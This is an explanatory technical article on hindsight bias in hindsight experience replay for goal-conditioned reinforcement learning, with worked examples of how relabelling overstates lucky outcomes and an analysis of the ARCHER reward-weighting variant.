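# Hindsight bias in stochastic environments and the methods proposed to correct it

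## Learning to reach goals from relabelled experience

Hindsight bias in reinforcement learning is an error in the values an agent learns when it trains on goals chosen after the outcomes of its actions are known. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The error arises in hindsight experience replay (HER), a 2017 training method that treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal from the start. This substitution makes a lucky success look reliable when chance decides part of the outcome, but it causes no such error when the same action always has the same result.

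*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to get from one square of a grid to another. The short route crosses a risky patch that stops the robot with probability 0.75, and a longer route avoids the patch. An agent trained by Q-learning, the standard way of learning what actions are worth, takes the long route, but an agent trained with HER takes the short one, succeeds less often and collects less reward. If the patch stops the robot, relabelling turns the attempt into a successful trip to the patch, and if the robot gets through, relabelling can turn the attempt into a successful trip to the far side. No relabelled sample shows the robot aiming for the far side and getting stuck, so the patch looks much safer than it is. Schramm and colleagues call this a survivorship bias.

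The term "hindsight bias" comes from psychology. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reported that people who had learned how an event ended gave that ending a probability 10.8 percentage points higher, on average, than people who had not. *ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) applied the term to HER.

### States, goals and values

At each step, the agent takes an action a in a state s and arrives in a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). In a deterministic environment, one next state has probability 1, while in a stochastic environment the same action in the same state can lead to different next states.

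A goal g is something the agent should bring about, and a function φ maps each state s to the goal it achieves. For a robot arm that moves a box, s includes the angles and speeds of all the joints, while φ(s) may be only the box's position. A goal-conditioned policy π(s, g) chooses actions based on both the current state and a goal.

The reward R(s′, g) is 1 if the new state s′ achieves the goal, meaning φ(s′) = g, and 0 otherwise. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which is one run from a start state. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The Q-value Q(s, a, g) is the expected discounted reward for goal g from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

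Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits the worth of an action into the reward on the next step and the discounted worth of whatever follows:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s′, g) + γ max Q(s′, a′, g) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in s′. The equation uses the maximum because the policy of interest always takes the action with the highest Q-value. If s′ ends the episode, the second term in the brackets is zero.

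For example, a robot moves among four cells and has a single action, "forward". From cell A, forward always leads to B. From B, it leads to C with probability 0.8 and to D, a ditch, with probability 0.2. Both C and D end the episode, and γ is 0.9. For the goal C, the value of forward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 at B and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at A. For the goal D, the values are 0.2 at B and 0.18 at A.

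### Rewards that come only at the goal

An agent does not usually know the transition probabilities, so it cannot solve the Bellman equation directly. Q-learning works from samples instead. After a transition from s to s′ the agent computes a target y = R(s′, g) + γ max Q(s′, a′, g) from its current estimates and moves the old estimate a little way towards it:

Q(s, a, g) ← Q(s, a, g) + η (y − Q(s, a, g))

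Here η is the learning rate, a small number. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained a single function over states and goals so that what the agent learns about some goals carries over to goals it has never seen. UVFA has come to mean goal-conditioned Q-learning in which every sample keeps its original goal, the one the agent was pursuing when it collected the experience. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, describe this method as ordinary Q-learning on an enlarged state, the pair (s, g), where g stays fixed during an episode.

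UVFA is hard to train when the goal is hard to reach. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the agent never reaches its goal. Every reward is then 0 and every target is 0 + γ × 0 = 0, so the estimates stay at zero no matter how many such episodes the agent collects.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, the goal is a random pattern, and the reward is −1 on every step until the pattern matches. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns and an episode has 40 steps, so an untrained agent almost never gets any reward other than −1. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that better exploration would not help, because the space is too large to search. Continuous tasks have the same difficulty. Blier and Ollivier point out that when the environment adds noise in n dimensions, the chance of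 landing within a distance ε of a chosen goal shrinks like εⁿ. In their test environment, UVFA no longer learned at all in six dimensions.

One remedy is a shaped reward, which increases as the agent gets closer to the goal. Designing one requires knowledge of the task, and the reward can mislead the agent. When Andrychowicz and colleagues tried simple distance-based rewards on a robot arm, the agent failed every task, and in some runs it learned not to touch the box.

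HER leaves the reward sparse and changes the stored data. It relies on a replay buffer, a large memory of past transitions. The agent stores each transition as it happens, and the training procedure repeatedly draws random batches from the buffer and applies the Q-learning update to them. According to Lanka and Wu, replay helps because one experience can be used in many updates and because a random batch does not consist of consecutive, nearly identical steps. Replay needs an off-policy learning rule, one that can learn from actions chosen by another policy, such as an older version of the agent. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the estimated value of the best action at s′, regardless of which action the agent took there.

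### The HER procedure

The goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude from this that an off-policy learner can replay an episode with any goal, and the most useful ones are those the episode reached.

The agent begins an ordinary episode with a goal, acts by its current policy with some random exploration, and stores each transition with the original goal and the reward for that goal. HER then takes a stored transition, picks a state that the agent reached later in the same episode, and uses the goal achieved in that state as the hindsight goal g′. HER recomputes the reward as R(s′, g′), and the learner applies the usual update to Q(s, a, g′). Replacing the goal and recomputing the reward is called relabelling.

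In the four-cell example, suppose the robot aims for C and falls into the ditch. The episode has two transitions, A to B and B to D, and both have reward 0 for the goal C. Relabelled with the goal D, the transition from B to D has reward 1, so the failed episode provides a learning signal. If all estimates start at zero and η is 0.1, one update raises Q(B, forward, D) from 0 to 0.1. An update on the transition from A to B then has the target 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so some of the value spreads back to A. However, the true value at B is only 0.2, and the relabelled samples are biased because every sample with D as a hindsight goal comes from an episode in which the robot fell.

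Andrychowicz and colleagues compared several ways of choosing hindsight goals. The "final" strategy stores each transition twice, once with the original goal and once with the last state of the episode as the goal. The "future" strategy draws k random states from those that come after the transition in the same episode. In the example, the transition from A to B could then receive either D or B itself as its goal, and B would give an immediate reward of 1. A third strategy draws from the whole episode, and a fourth draws from all the states the agent has encountered in training.

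The "future" strategy did best, with k equal to 4 or 8, and k = 4 is the usual choice. The share of training samples with a hindsight goal is then h = k/(k+1), or 80 per cent for k = 4, compared with half under the "final" strategy. Values of k above 8 made results worse, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed to the small amount of data left with original goals.

Andrychowicz and colleagues' main experiment used a simulated Fetch robot arm with seven joints and three tasks: pushing a box to a target on a table, hitting a puck so that it slides to a target out of reach, and picking up a box and holding it at a target in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at the target. They trained the arm with DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions in which a second network proposes the action. They compared DDPG with HER, DDPG alone, and DDPG with a bonus for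 visiting rarely seen states but no HER, and averaged the results over five random seeds. An episode counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding.

DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks, and adding the exploration bonus led to some progress only on sliding. With HER, the agent solved all three almost perfectly, although only the "future" strategy achieved this on sliding. On the bit-flipping task, Q-learning with a neural network solved problems of at most 13 bits without HER and up to 50 bits with it.

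These large differences explain why HER became a standard method, but they don't show much about how it performs when outcomes depend on chance. Flipping a bit always has the same effect, and Schramm and colleagues class the simulated Fetch tasks as deterministic too. Andrychowicz and colleagues did introduce some uncertainty when they moved the pick-and-place policy to a physical robot, which located the box by camera. The policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in five of five after they retrained it with noise added to the observations. That noise affected only the observations, so the simulated actions had the same effects as before.

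### Bias, variance and fixed points

A fixed point of a learning rule is a set of Q-values that the rule leaves unchanged on average, although individual updates still move them. In the four-cell example, the target for Q(B, forward, C) is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If the estimate is at its true value of 0.8 and η is 0.1, a success raises it to 0.82 and a failure lowers it to 0.72. The rise of 0.02 happens four times as often as the fall of 0.08, so the average change is zero.

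Blier and Ollivier call a method unbiased if its average update is correct, so that the true Q-values are a fixed point. In this sense, UVFA is unbiased in every environment. They prove that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments where the agent can reach any goal from any state, but it can be biased in stochastic ones.

More data can, at least in principle, remove the error caused by variance, the scatter of individual samples around their average, but it does not remove bias. With complete data, the average of 100 targets typically misses 0.8 by about 0.04, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.004. If half of the falls into the ditch are missing from the data, successes make up 0.8/0.9 of the remaining samples, and the fixed point moves from 0.8 to about 0.89. More data of the same kind then brings the estimate closer to this wrong value.

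An unbiased method can do worse than a biased one on any realistic amount of data. For example, a payment of 100 that arrives with probability 0.008 averages 0.8 per attempt, but there is about a 45 per cent chance of receiving nothing in 100 attempts. Similarly, when goals are hard to reach, UVFA's updates are right on average, but nearly all of them contain no reward. A correction to HER therefore has to be judged on both its bias and the amount of data it needs.

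### The 2018 request for an unbiased HER

OpenAI researchers, including seven of the ten who developed HER, raised the problem within a year. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) released a set of simulated tasks for the Fetch arm and a robotic hand, along with a list of research ideas for others to pursue. One of these ideas is an "Unbiased HER". They write that HER changes how often each combination of state, action, next state and goal appears in training, and does so "in an unprincipled way". In an extremely stochastic environment, this could in theory make training impossible.

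One example of hindsight bias involves an action that sends the agent to a random state and then ends the episode. With 100 possible states, the action has a 1% chance of reaching any particular goal. After relabelling, it appears to succeed every time, because whichever state the agent reached is treated as the goal.

Plappert and colleagues add that they had not noticed the problem in practice. That is weak reassurance, because the Fetch tasks they used involve so little randomness. They suggest importance sampling, which multiplies each sample by an importance weight to correct for drawing it too often or too rarely. They expected these weights to cancel the bias, but probably also to make the variance of the updates prohibitively high.

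## Why relabelling overstates lucky outcomes

Plappert and colleagues illustrated hindsight bias with an extreme case, an action that sends the agent anywhere at random. A much milder risk is enough to change what an agent does. A problem with two actions shows how large the error is and when it leads to a wrong choice.

### The gamble example

An agent in state s can try to reach the goal g by a gamble or a detour. The gamble takes it to g in one step with probability p = 0.25 and otherwise drops it into a trap, where the episode ends. The detour passes through five intermediate states and always reaches g on the sixth step. The reward is 1 on arrival, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The original goal is g in every episode. The relabelled share h is 0.8 because there are the usual four hindsight goals for each original one.

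The true Q-value of the gamble is 0.25. The detour delays a certain reward by five steps, so it is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An agent with correct values takes the detour and always arrives.

Suppose training draws 1,000 samples of the gamble from the replay buffer. The agent reached g in 250 of them and fell into the trap in the other 750. HER keeps the original goal in a fifth of the samples and substitutes a hindsight goal in the rest. The gamble ends the episode, so the only possible hindsight goal is the place where the agent landed.

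| | Reached g | Fell into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal kept | 50 samples, labelled g | 150 samples, labelled g |
| Hindsight goal | 200 samples, labelled g | 600 samples, labelled "trap" |

The estimate of Q(s, gamble, g) depends only on the 400 samples labelled g. Of these, 250 are successes, so the gamble appears to work with probability 0.625. In general, a success always carries the label g, whether HER relabels it or not. A failure carries that label only if HER keeps the original goal. The success rate among samples labelled g is therefore

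p / (p + (1 − h)(1 − p)) = p / (1 − h + hp)

With p = 0.25 and h = 0.8 this is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625.

HER removes four out of five failures from the samples from which the agent learns about g, without inventing any successes. The true odds of success are 1 to 3, but the odds in the samples are 5 to 3. In general, relabelling multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − h), which equals k + 1 when HER uses k hindsight goals per original goal. *GCHR* (2025), which builds on HER, presents it as a benefit that relabelled transitions have positive rewards by construction. For the gamble, this means that no hindsight sample can record a failure.

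The detour keeps its correct value of 0.59 because each of its steps has only one possible result. Since 0.625 is more than 0.59, an agent trained with HER gambles. It reaches the goal in a quarter of its episodes instead of all of them, and its average discounted reward falls from 0.59 to 0.25.

### How the error changes with h and p

The table gives the estimated value of the gamble for several true probabilities and relabelled shares. A relabelled share of 0.5 means one hindsight goal per original goal, 0.8 means four, and 0.89 means eight.

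| True p | h = 0.5 | h = 0.8 | h = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Any estimate above 0.59 makes the agent gamble. For p = 0.25, this happens once h exceeds about 0.77. With three hindsight goals per original goal (k = 3), the estimate is 0.57 and the agent still takes the detour, but with four it gambles. The 0.59 threshold depends on the length of the detour, so k = 4 is not a general cutoff. A longer detour would be worth less, so an agent would abandon it at a smaller h.

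With h fixed at 0.8, the agent makes the wrong choice for any p between about 0.22 and 0.59. Below that range it overrates the gamble but still prefers the detour, and above it the gamble is the better choice. The overestimate is largest at p = 0.31, which the agent estimates as 0.69. For very unlikely events the absolute error is small, but the estimate approaches five times the true probability, so a 1 per cent chance appears as 4.8 per cent. This could still mislead an agent whose alternatives are also poor, such as one choosing between a 1 per cent gamble and a sure action worth 0.03.

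The formula is correct when p is 0 or 1, because the result of the gamble is then certain. When h = 1, the estimate is 1 for every positive p, because no failures remain under the label g. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes a related gap in goal-conditioned supervised learning, a method that drops the reward and trains the policy to imitate relabelled trajectories. If a trajectory ends far from its original goal, this training does not count the miss as evidence against the actions.

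The gamble also looks too good for the goal "trap". No episode aims at the trap, so every sample with that label comes from a fall, and the estimated value of the gamble for reaching the trap is 1 instead of 0.75. The estimated probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1.625, although only one can occur at a time. Relabelling inflates the estimated probability of every chance outcome, including unwanted ones. This does harm when the agent pursues one of those outcomes as a goal and a more reliable route to it exists.

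### Bayes' rule and the bias ratio

HER chooses a hindsight goal from states that followed the outcome, so knowing that goal reveals information about what happened. The usual argument for relabelling, which also appears in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), is that goals do not affect the environment. This is true of the goal the agent pursued, because the agent had it before acting and the trap opens equally often for every goal, but it does not make a hindsight goal independent of the outcome.

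Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new information, gives the size of the effect. Let f(g | s, a) be the probability that a training sample of action a in state s carries the label g. Let f(g | s′) be the same probability once the next state s′ is known. The probability that the next state is s′ and the label is g is P(s′ | s, a) × f(g | s′). Dividing by the probability of the label gives the distribution of next states among samples labelled g:

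P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × f(g | s′) / f(g | s, a)

Schramm and colleagues prove this as the first proposition of their paper. Their version also conditions on the goal the policy pursued and the number of steps left in the episode, because both affect which states can become hindsight goals. The proof relies first on the environment being Markov, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Second, it relies on the label no longer depending on s or a once s′ is known, because HER either keeps the original goal or picks one from the rest of the trajectory.

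The bias ratio is f(g | s′) / f(g | s, a). It is above 1 when the next state makes g more likely to become the label, and below 1 when it makes g less likely. In the gamble example, a success always gets the label g, so f(g | s′) is 1. After a fall into the trap, it is 0.2, the share of samples that keep their original goal. The average over both outcomes, f(g | s, a), is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. The ratio is therefore 1/0.4 = 2.5 for success and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for the trap. Multiplying these ratios by the true probabilities gives 0.625 for success and 0.375 for the trap, which matches the sample count.

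The general form also covers luck that comes before the end of an episode. Suppose the agent must take two risky steps, from s to a midpoint m and from m to g. Each succeeds with a chance of 0.5, and failing either one leads to the trap. The overall chance of reaching g is still 0.25. The second step has p = 0.5, but its success rate in the samples is 0.83.

After the first step, reaching m makes g only somewhat more likely as a label, because the episode may still fail and the "future" strategy picks m itself as the hindsight goal half the time. So f(g | m) is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4, compared with 0.2 after a fall and 0.3 on average. The first step appears to succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.4/0.3 = 0.67. The estimated chance of completing both steps is 0.56, less than the 0.625 for the single gamble but more than twice the true value.

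### Why more data does not remove the error

The overestimate is a fixed point of the learning rule. At an estimate of 0.625 and a learning rate of 0.1, a success raises the estimate by 0.0375 and a failure lowers it by 0.0625. Successes outnumber failures by 5 to 3 among the samples labelled g, so these changes cancel out on average. If the estimate starts at the true value of 0.25, the first update raises it by 0.0375 on average, and later updates move it closer to 0.625.

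A larger buffer does not correct the estimate, because it contains the same proportions of successes and failures. Acting on the estimate does not correct it either, no matter how many times the agent fails. The agent falls into the trap in three out of four episodes, but when training draws those falls from the buffer, HER relabels four fifths of them as successful trips to the trap.

Schramm and colleagues found one exception to this bias. Their Q-function takes two goals as input, the one the policy pursues and the one that earns the reward, and HER replaces only the reward goal. If goals form a continuous space, a hindsight goal has zero probability of exactly matching the pursued goal, so any sample in which the two goals match must have kept its original goal. These samples contain the right share of failures, so the values that guide the policy are correct in the limit.

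Schramm and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice. A neural network generalises from neighbouring goals, where the data are biased, and the error could persist until the agent has gathered an unacceptably large amount of data. The exception does not apply to the gamble example, because a success there reproduces the goal g exactly.

### Why HER is unbiased in deterministic environments

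If an action can lead to only one next state, learning the hindsight goal cannot change the probability of that state, so f(g | s′) equals f(g | s, a) and the bias ratio is 1. Blier and Ollivier prove that the average HER update is then a correct step towards the target in the Bellman equation, provided three conditions hold. The next state must be a continuous function of the state and action, which is automatically true if there are finitely many of both. Every state must be reachable from every other by some sequence of actions. The exploration policy must leave every action possible in every state, whatever the goal. If the number of states is also finite, the true Q-values are the only fixed point.

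The proof looks at how often each combination of state, action, next state and goal appears in training. For samples with original goals, this frequency is the product of a weight for the state, action and goal and the true transition probability P(s′ | s, a). For samples with hindsight goals, the weight depends on s′ as well, and this dependence is the source of the bias. In a deterministic environment, however, s and a determine s′, so a weight that depends on s′ depends only on s and a after all. The frequency of every combination then takes the form

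w(s, a, g) × P(s′ | s, a)

The weight w determines how often training updates a Q-value, and P determines the average target of those updates. HER changes w but not P. The other two conditions keep w above zero for every combination. If w were zero for one of them, training would never update its Q-value, and a wrong value could persist.

This explains why HER could succeed on the simulated robot tasks that made it popular. The theorem covers only the average update, so it does not imply fast or stable training. The weight w also depends on the exploration policy and on the relabelling, and a network that cannot fit every Q-value exactly will fit the heavily weighted ones best. Two unbiased methods can therefore produce different policies even in a deterministic environment.

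Blier and Ollivier mention that using only the goal the agent had already achieved in state s, before it acted, removes the bias in stochastic environments too. That goal cannot depend on the outcome of the action. But it teaches the agent nothing about reaching goals further away, so sparse rewards remain a problem.

### The freeze action

In their other theorem, Blier and Ollivier add a "freeze" action to any environment with finitely many states. This action sends the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random and holds it there for the rest of the episode. They add a marker to each state to show whether the agent is frozen. The goals are the original states without the marker, so a frozen agent can still be at its goal. They prove that if exploration visits every state and tries every action for every goal, any fixed point of HER overestimates the value of the freeze action in every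 unfrozen state and for every goal.

The proof first shows that HER values the frozen states correctly, because nothing random happens after the freeze. Any error must therefore come from the jump. Some samples of the jump labelled g have their original goals, and in these the agent is equally likely to have landed in any state. The others were relabelled in hindsight with the state where the agent landed and stayed, so in these it always landed in g. Mixing the two groups makes g's share of the landings greater than its true probability of 1/S, where S is the number of states.

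The theorem establishes that the value is too high but not by how much. The frequencies in the proof give the size of the error for a particular case. Take 100 states and h = 0.8, and assume that the agent tries the action equally often for all goals. Out of 100,000 jumps, 1,000 aimed at g. HER keeps the original goal in 200 of these, and the agent reached g in 2 of them. HER relabels 80,000 of the 100,000 jumps, and one in a hundred of those landed in g, which gives 800 more samples with the label g. Of the 1,000 samples labelled g, 802 are successes. In terms of h and S, the apparent success rate is

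h + (1 − h)/S = 0.8 + 0.2/100 = 0.802

The true rate is 0.01. The estimates for all 100 goals add up to about 80, although the agent can land in only one state. Blier and Ollivier write h as α, but in the informal sketch at the start of their proof, α is the share of original goals.

The jump gets a much larger overestimate than the gamble mainly because the agent pursues many goals. In the gamble example, every episode had g as its goal, so 150 failures kept that label. If only half of the gambles had g as their goal, 75 failures would have kept it, and the estimate would have risen from 0.625 to 0.75. An agent with many goals collects few failed attempts at each one, while relabelling takes successes for that goal from episodes with any original goal.

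Blier and Ollivier's theorem proves that HER overvalues the freeze action, but it doesn't prove their further claim that HER will learn to choose it always. That depends on the alternatives. With γ = 0.9, a sure route of three steps is worth 0.81 and one of four steps is worth 0.73. If the rest of the environment is deterministic, an agent that values the freeze action at 0.802 will take it when at least four steps from the goal and walk when closer. Blier and Ollivier reward every step spent at the goal, not just arrival, but this multiplies both values by the same factor, so the comparison is unchanged. In their experiments on a torus, a space whose opposite edges join, HER did settle on the freeze action and failed to learn the task.

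### Four errors that papers call "bias"

The error in the gamble and the freeze action arises because the hindsight goal depends on a chance outcome. Papers on HER also use "bias" for three other problems, and a method that reduces one of them may not reduce the error caused by chance.

Lanka and Wu use "hindsight bias" to mean a mismatch between the relabelled action and the policy. Relabelling pairs a recorded action with a new goal, as if the policy would have chosen the same action for that goal. The policy often would not, so the training data make the action look more probable than it is. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* makes the same observation in more neutral terms, saying that relabelling makes a trajectory off-policy because the policy generally acts differently for different goals.

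This policy mismatch does not by itself distort one-step Q-learning, because Q-learning is off-policy. The two theorems and the gamble example show that the mismatch is separate from the error due to chance. In the gamble example, all the samples labelled g come from episodes that aimed at g, so there is no mismatch, but the estimate is still too high by 0.375. In a deterministic environment, the true Q-values are a fixed point even when there is a lot of mismatch.

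In *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization*, Manela and Biess (2019) focus on relabelled samples in which the action had no influence on the result. In one example, a football player misses the ball in a penalty kick. The ball stays where it was, and relabelling treats that spot as the target, so the missed kick counts as a success. The same happens when a robot arm fails to touch the box it should push. In another example, they add an action to the bit-flipping task that changes nothing and ends the episode. Its hindsight goal is always the existing pattern, so the useless action receives the best possible reward every time.

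These examples involve no chance. Doing nothing does leave the ball where it lies, and an agent that stored a separate value for every combination of state, action and goal could learn this without changing its values for other goals. But a neural network may carry the high value over to goals that the agent has not reached, and Manela and Biess argue that a buffer full of such samples makes the estimates too optimistic. The theorem for deterministic environments does not rule this out, because it concerns the average update and not what a network learns from an unhelpful mixture of data. The gamble example has no such uninformative samples, since both outcomes move the agent.

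Multi-step targets introduce a further error. Where the usual target uses one recorded reward, an n-step target adds up n of them before it turns to an estimate, which spreads information about rewards faster. However, those rewards depend on the actions that the agent took for its original goal. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, derive the size of the resulting error for deterministic policies:

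Σ γⁱ [ Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ, g), g) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ, g) ], for i = 1 to n − 1

Here sᵢ and aᵢ are the state and the recorded action i steps after the transition being updated. Each term compares the action the policy would choose for the new goal with the recorded action. The sum is empty when n = 1, so the error does not occur in the standard one-step version of HER. The error is also zero if the policy would choose the recorded actions for the new goal.

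Suppose a recorded path reaches the hindsight goal on its third step, but the current policy could have reached it on the second. With γ = 0.9, the three-step target for the first action is 0.9² = 0.81, while the correct value is 0.9. Policy mismatch causes this error, because the target for the first action depends on the slow recorded actions that followed it. Yang and colleagues expect most terms in the sum to be positive, since training pushes the policy towards better actions than the recorded ones. Multi-step targets would then tend to be too low, whereas hindsight bias makes the values of lucky actions too high.

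The gamble ends after one step, so its multi-step target is the same as its one-step target. Removing the multi-step error would leave the estimate at 0.625, and the agent would still gamble.

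## ARCHER: larger rewards for relabelled experience

ARCHER is a variant of HER that gives larger rewards to relabelled experience than to experience with its original goal. The name stands for "Aggressive Rewards to Counter bias in HER", but by bias Lanka and Wu meant policy mismatch, not the overestimate of lucky outcomes. They found that ARCHER learned faster than HER on two simulated tasks with no randomness. In the gamble example, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, ARCHER's weights do not stop the agent from gambling.

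### The recorded action under a new goal

Lanka and Wu object to HER because the policy might not choose the recorded action if it were given the hindsight goal. For example, a robot aims for a room on the right, turns left by mistake and ends up in a room on the left. Relabelling changes the goal to the left room and keeps the left turn as the action. But given that goal, the robot's half-trained policy might turn left only 30 per cent of the time.

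The state that followed the action is then also unlikely, and Lanka and Wu add that this uncertainty compounds over the episode. For instance, a policy that would repeat each recorded action with probability 0.9 would repeat all 50 actions of an episode with probability of about 0.005.

In this argument, the next state is unlikely only because the action is unlikely. Turning left always leads to the left room, so the environment adds no uncertainty.

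Lanka and Wu write that the network would ideally infer what it would have done if the hindsight goal had been the real one, but they consider this beyond current learning methods. ARCHER instead changes the policy to fit the data. A larger reward for a relabelled success raises the Q-value of the recorded action for the hindsight goal. The actor, the network that proposes actions in DDPG, is trained to output actions with high Q-values, so it becomes more likely to output the recorded action for that goal.

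This is reasonable when the action reliably leads to the goal. Turning left is a good way to reach the left room, and the robot benefits from learning this early. But if a risky action reached the goal by luck, the same reasoning would also justify pushing the policy towards that action.

Later methods address the mismatch more directly. In *Addressing Hindsight Bias in Multigoal Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2023) correct for the changed likelihood of the relabelled data. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the probabilities of the recorded action under the original and relabelled goals, and also gives the hindsight samples a separate weight.

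### Two weights and the sign of the reward

ARCHER multiplies the reward by λr if a sample has its original goal g and by λh if it has a hindsight goal g′:

original goal: r = λr × R(s′, g)

hindsight goal: r = λh × R(s′, g′)

The rest of the update is the same as in HER, which is the special case λr = λh = 1. Lanka and Wu require the weights to make hindsight rewards numerically greater than original ones. For the same underlying reward R, this means

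λh × R > λr × R

If R is positive, λh must be larger than λr. If R is negative, dividing both sides by R reverses the inequality, so λr must be larger. With R = +1, the weights λr = 0.5 and λh = 1 give 0.5 for an original goal and 1 for a hindsight goal, as intended. With R = −1, the same weights give −0.5 for an original goal and −1 for a hindsight goal, so the weights must be swapped to make the hindsight reward larger.

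The weights also affect different samples under the two kinds of reward. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the weights change only the rewards for successes, because zero times any weight is zero. For the same reason, they change only the rewards for steps that miss the goal when the reward is 0 for success and −1 otherwise. Lanka and Wu's explanation, that a large reward for a relabelled success draws the policy towards the recorded action, literally applies only to the first case. In the second, ARCHER reduces the penalty for the relabelled steps that come before the success.

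In both cases the Q-function receives only a state, an action and a goal, and these inputs don't indicate whether the goal is original or hindsight. If both kinds of sample occur for the same inputs, the estimate settles on an average of the two reward scales, weighted by the share of relabelled samples.

### Experiments on Reacher and Finger

Lanka and Wu tested ARCHER on two simulated control tasks from *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018). In Reacher, an arm with two joints must place its tip on a target. In Finger, a similar arm must flick a spinner so that the spinner's tip stops on a target. The target and starting position are both random. An episode lasts 50 steps and counts as a success if the tip is on the target at the last step.

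They trained DDPG agents for 2,000 cycles, each with 16 episodes followed by 40 training steps, and averaged the learning curves over five random seeds. Besides plain HER, they tried six pairs of weights for the original and hindsight rewards: 0.5 and 1, 1 and 2, and 0.5 and 2, each in both orders.

The main experiment used the −1/0 reward and the "final" strategy. The agents learned fastest with the larger weight on original rewards, which is ARCHER's weighting for negative rewards. With the weights reversed, they learned more slowly than with plain HER. Training on only original goals or only hindsight goals was also worse than mixing the two.

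Lanka and Wu then varied the set-up:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward of 0 or +1 | The order reversed: a larger weight on hindsight rewards beat HER, and a smaller one did worse |
| Larger target, so success is more common | ARCHER led at first; the other settings caught up on Reacher but not on Finger |
| "Future" strategy with k = 4 | ARCHER learned fastest |
| Shaped reward based on distance to the target | ARCHER beat HER, but final performance was lower than with the other rewards |

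The reversal with positive rewards is the best evidence for the method. Changing the size of the rewards can act like changing the learning rate, so a single good setting might have been lucky tuning. Lanka and Wu argue that the reversal rules this out. The mirrored pairs support their argument, because the "final" strategy stores equal numbers of original and hindsight samples, so swapping the weights doesn't change the average weight.

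However, the experiments do not show that policy mismatch causes the difference. Lanka and Wu did not measure how often the policy would have chosen the recorded actions, or whether ARCHER increased that frequency. Policy mismatch also does not bias one-step Q-learning, although it may slow training.

ARCHER's advantage was mostly speed. Lanka and Wu note that in some experiments plain HER caught up after a number of samples that varied with the task. They suggest that original and hindsight experience become more alike as the policy improves and the bias shrinks, and they propose reducing the difference between the weights during training. Faster learning can still be valuable for training a physical robot, where only a few episodes may be practical, though Lanka and Wu did not test ARCHER on one. ARCHER requires only two extra numbers and no extra network.

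Neither task can show how ARCHER handles random outcomes. Tassa and colleagues define the next state as a function of the current state and action, so chance affects only how an episode begins. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) describes another version of Reacher as deterministic, with a random initial state. Lanka and Wu added random noise to the actions for exploration, but the buffer stores the noisy action, which has only one possible result from a given state.

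The bias ratio is therefore 1 in both tasks, so HER has no hindsight bias there for ARCHER to correct. *Cluster-based Sampling in Hindsight Experience Replay for Robot Control* (Kim and Har, 2022) later combined ARCHER with a new way of choosing episodes from the buffer, but used the simulated Fetch tasks, which are also deterministic.

### ARCHER on the gamble example

Lanka and Wu did not analyse a task with chance outcomes, so the calculations below are this report's own. They apply the paper's weights, λr = 0.5 and λh = 1, to the gamble example, where the reward is 1 for reaching g and 0 otherwise.

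Of the 400 samples of the gamble labelled g, 50 are successes with their original goal and now earn 0.5 each. Another 200 are relabelled successes and earn 1 each. The remaining 150 are falls into the trap and earn nothing. The estimated value is

(50 × 0.5 + 200 × 1 + 150 × 0) / 400 = 0.5625

The gamble's estimated value was 0.625 under HER, and ARCHER multiplies it by 0.9, giving about 0.56. The last step of the detour always reaches g. A fifth of its samples keep their original goal and earn a reward of 0.5, and the relabelled samples earn 1, so the average reward is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. Five steps of discounting reduce this to 0.53, which is 0.9 times the correct value of 0.59. The gamble still has the higher estimated value, so the agent still takes it.

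Other weights do not help. In this example, HER relabels the same share h of the successes for both actions, so both estimates are multiplied by

(1 − h) × λr + h × λh

| λr | λh | Factor | Gamble | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

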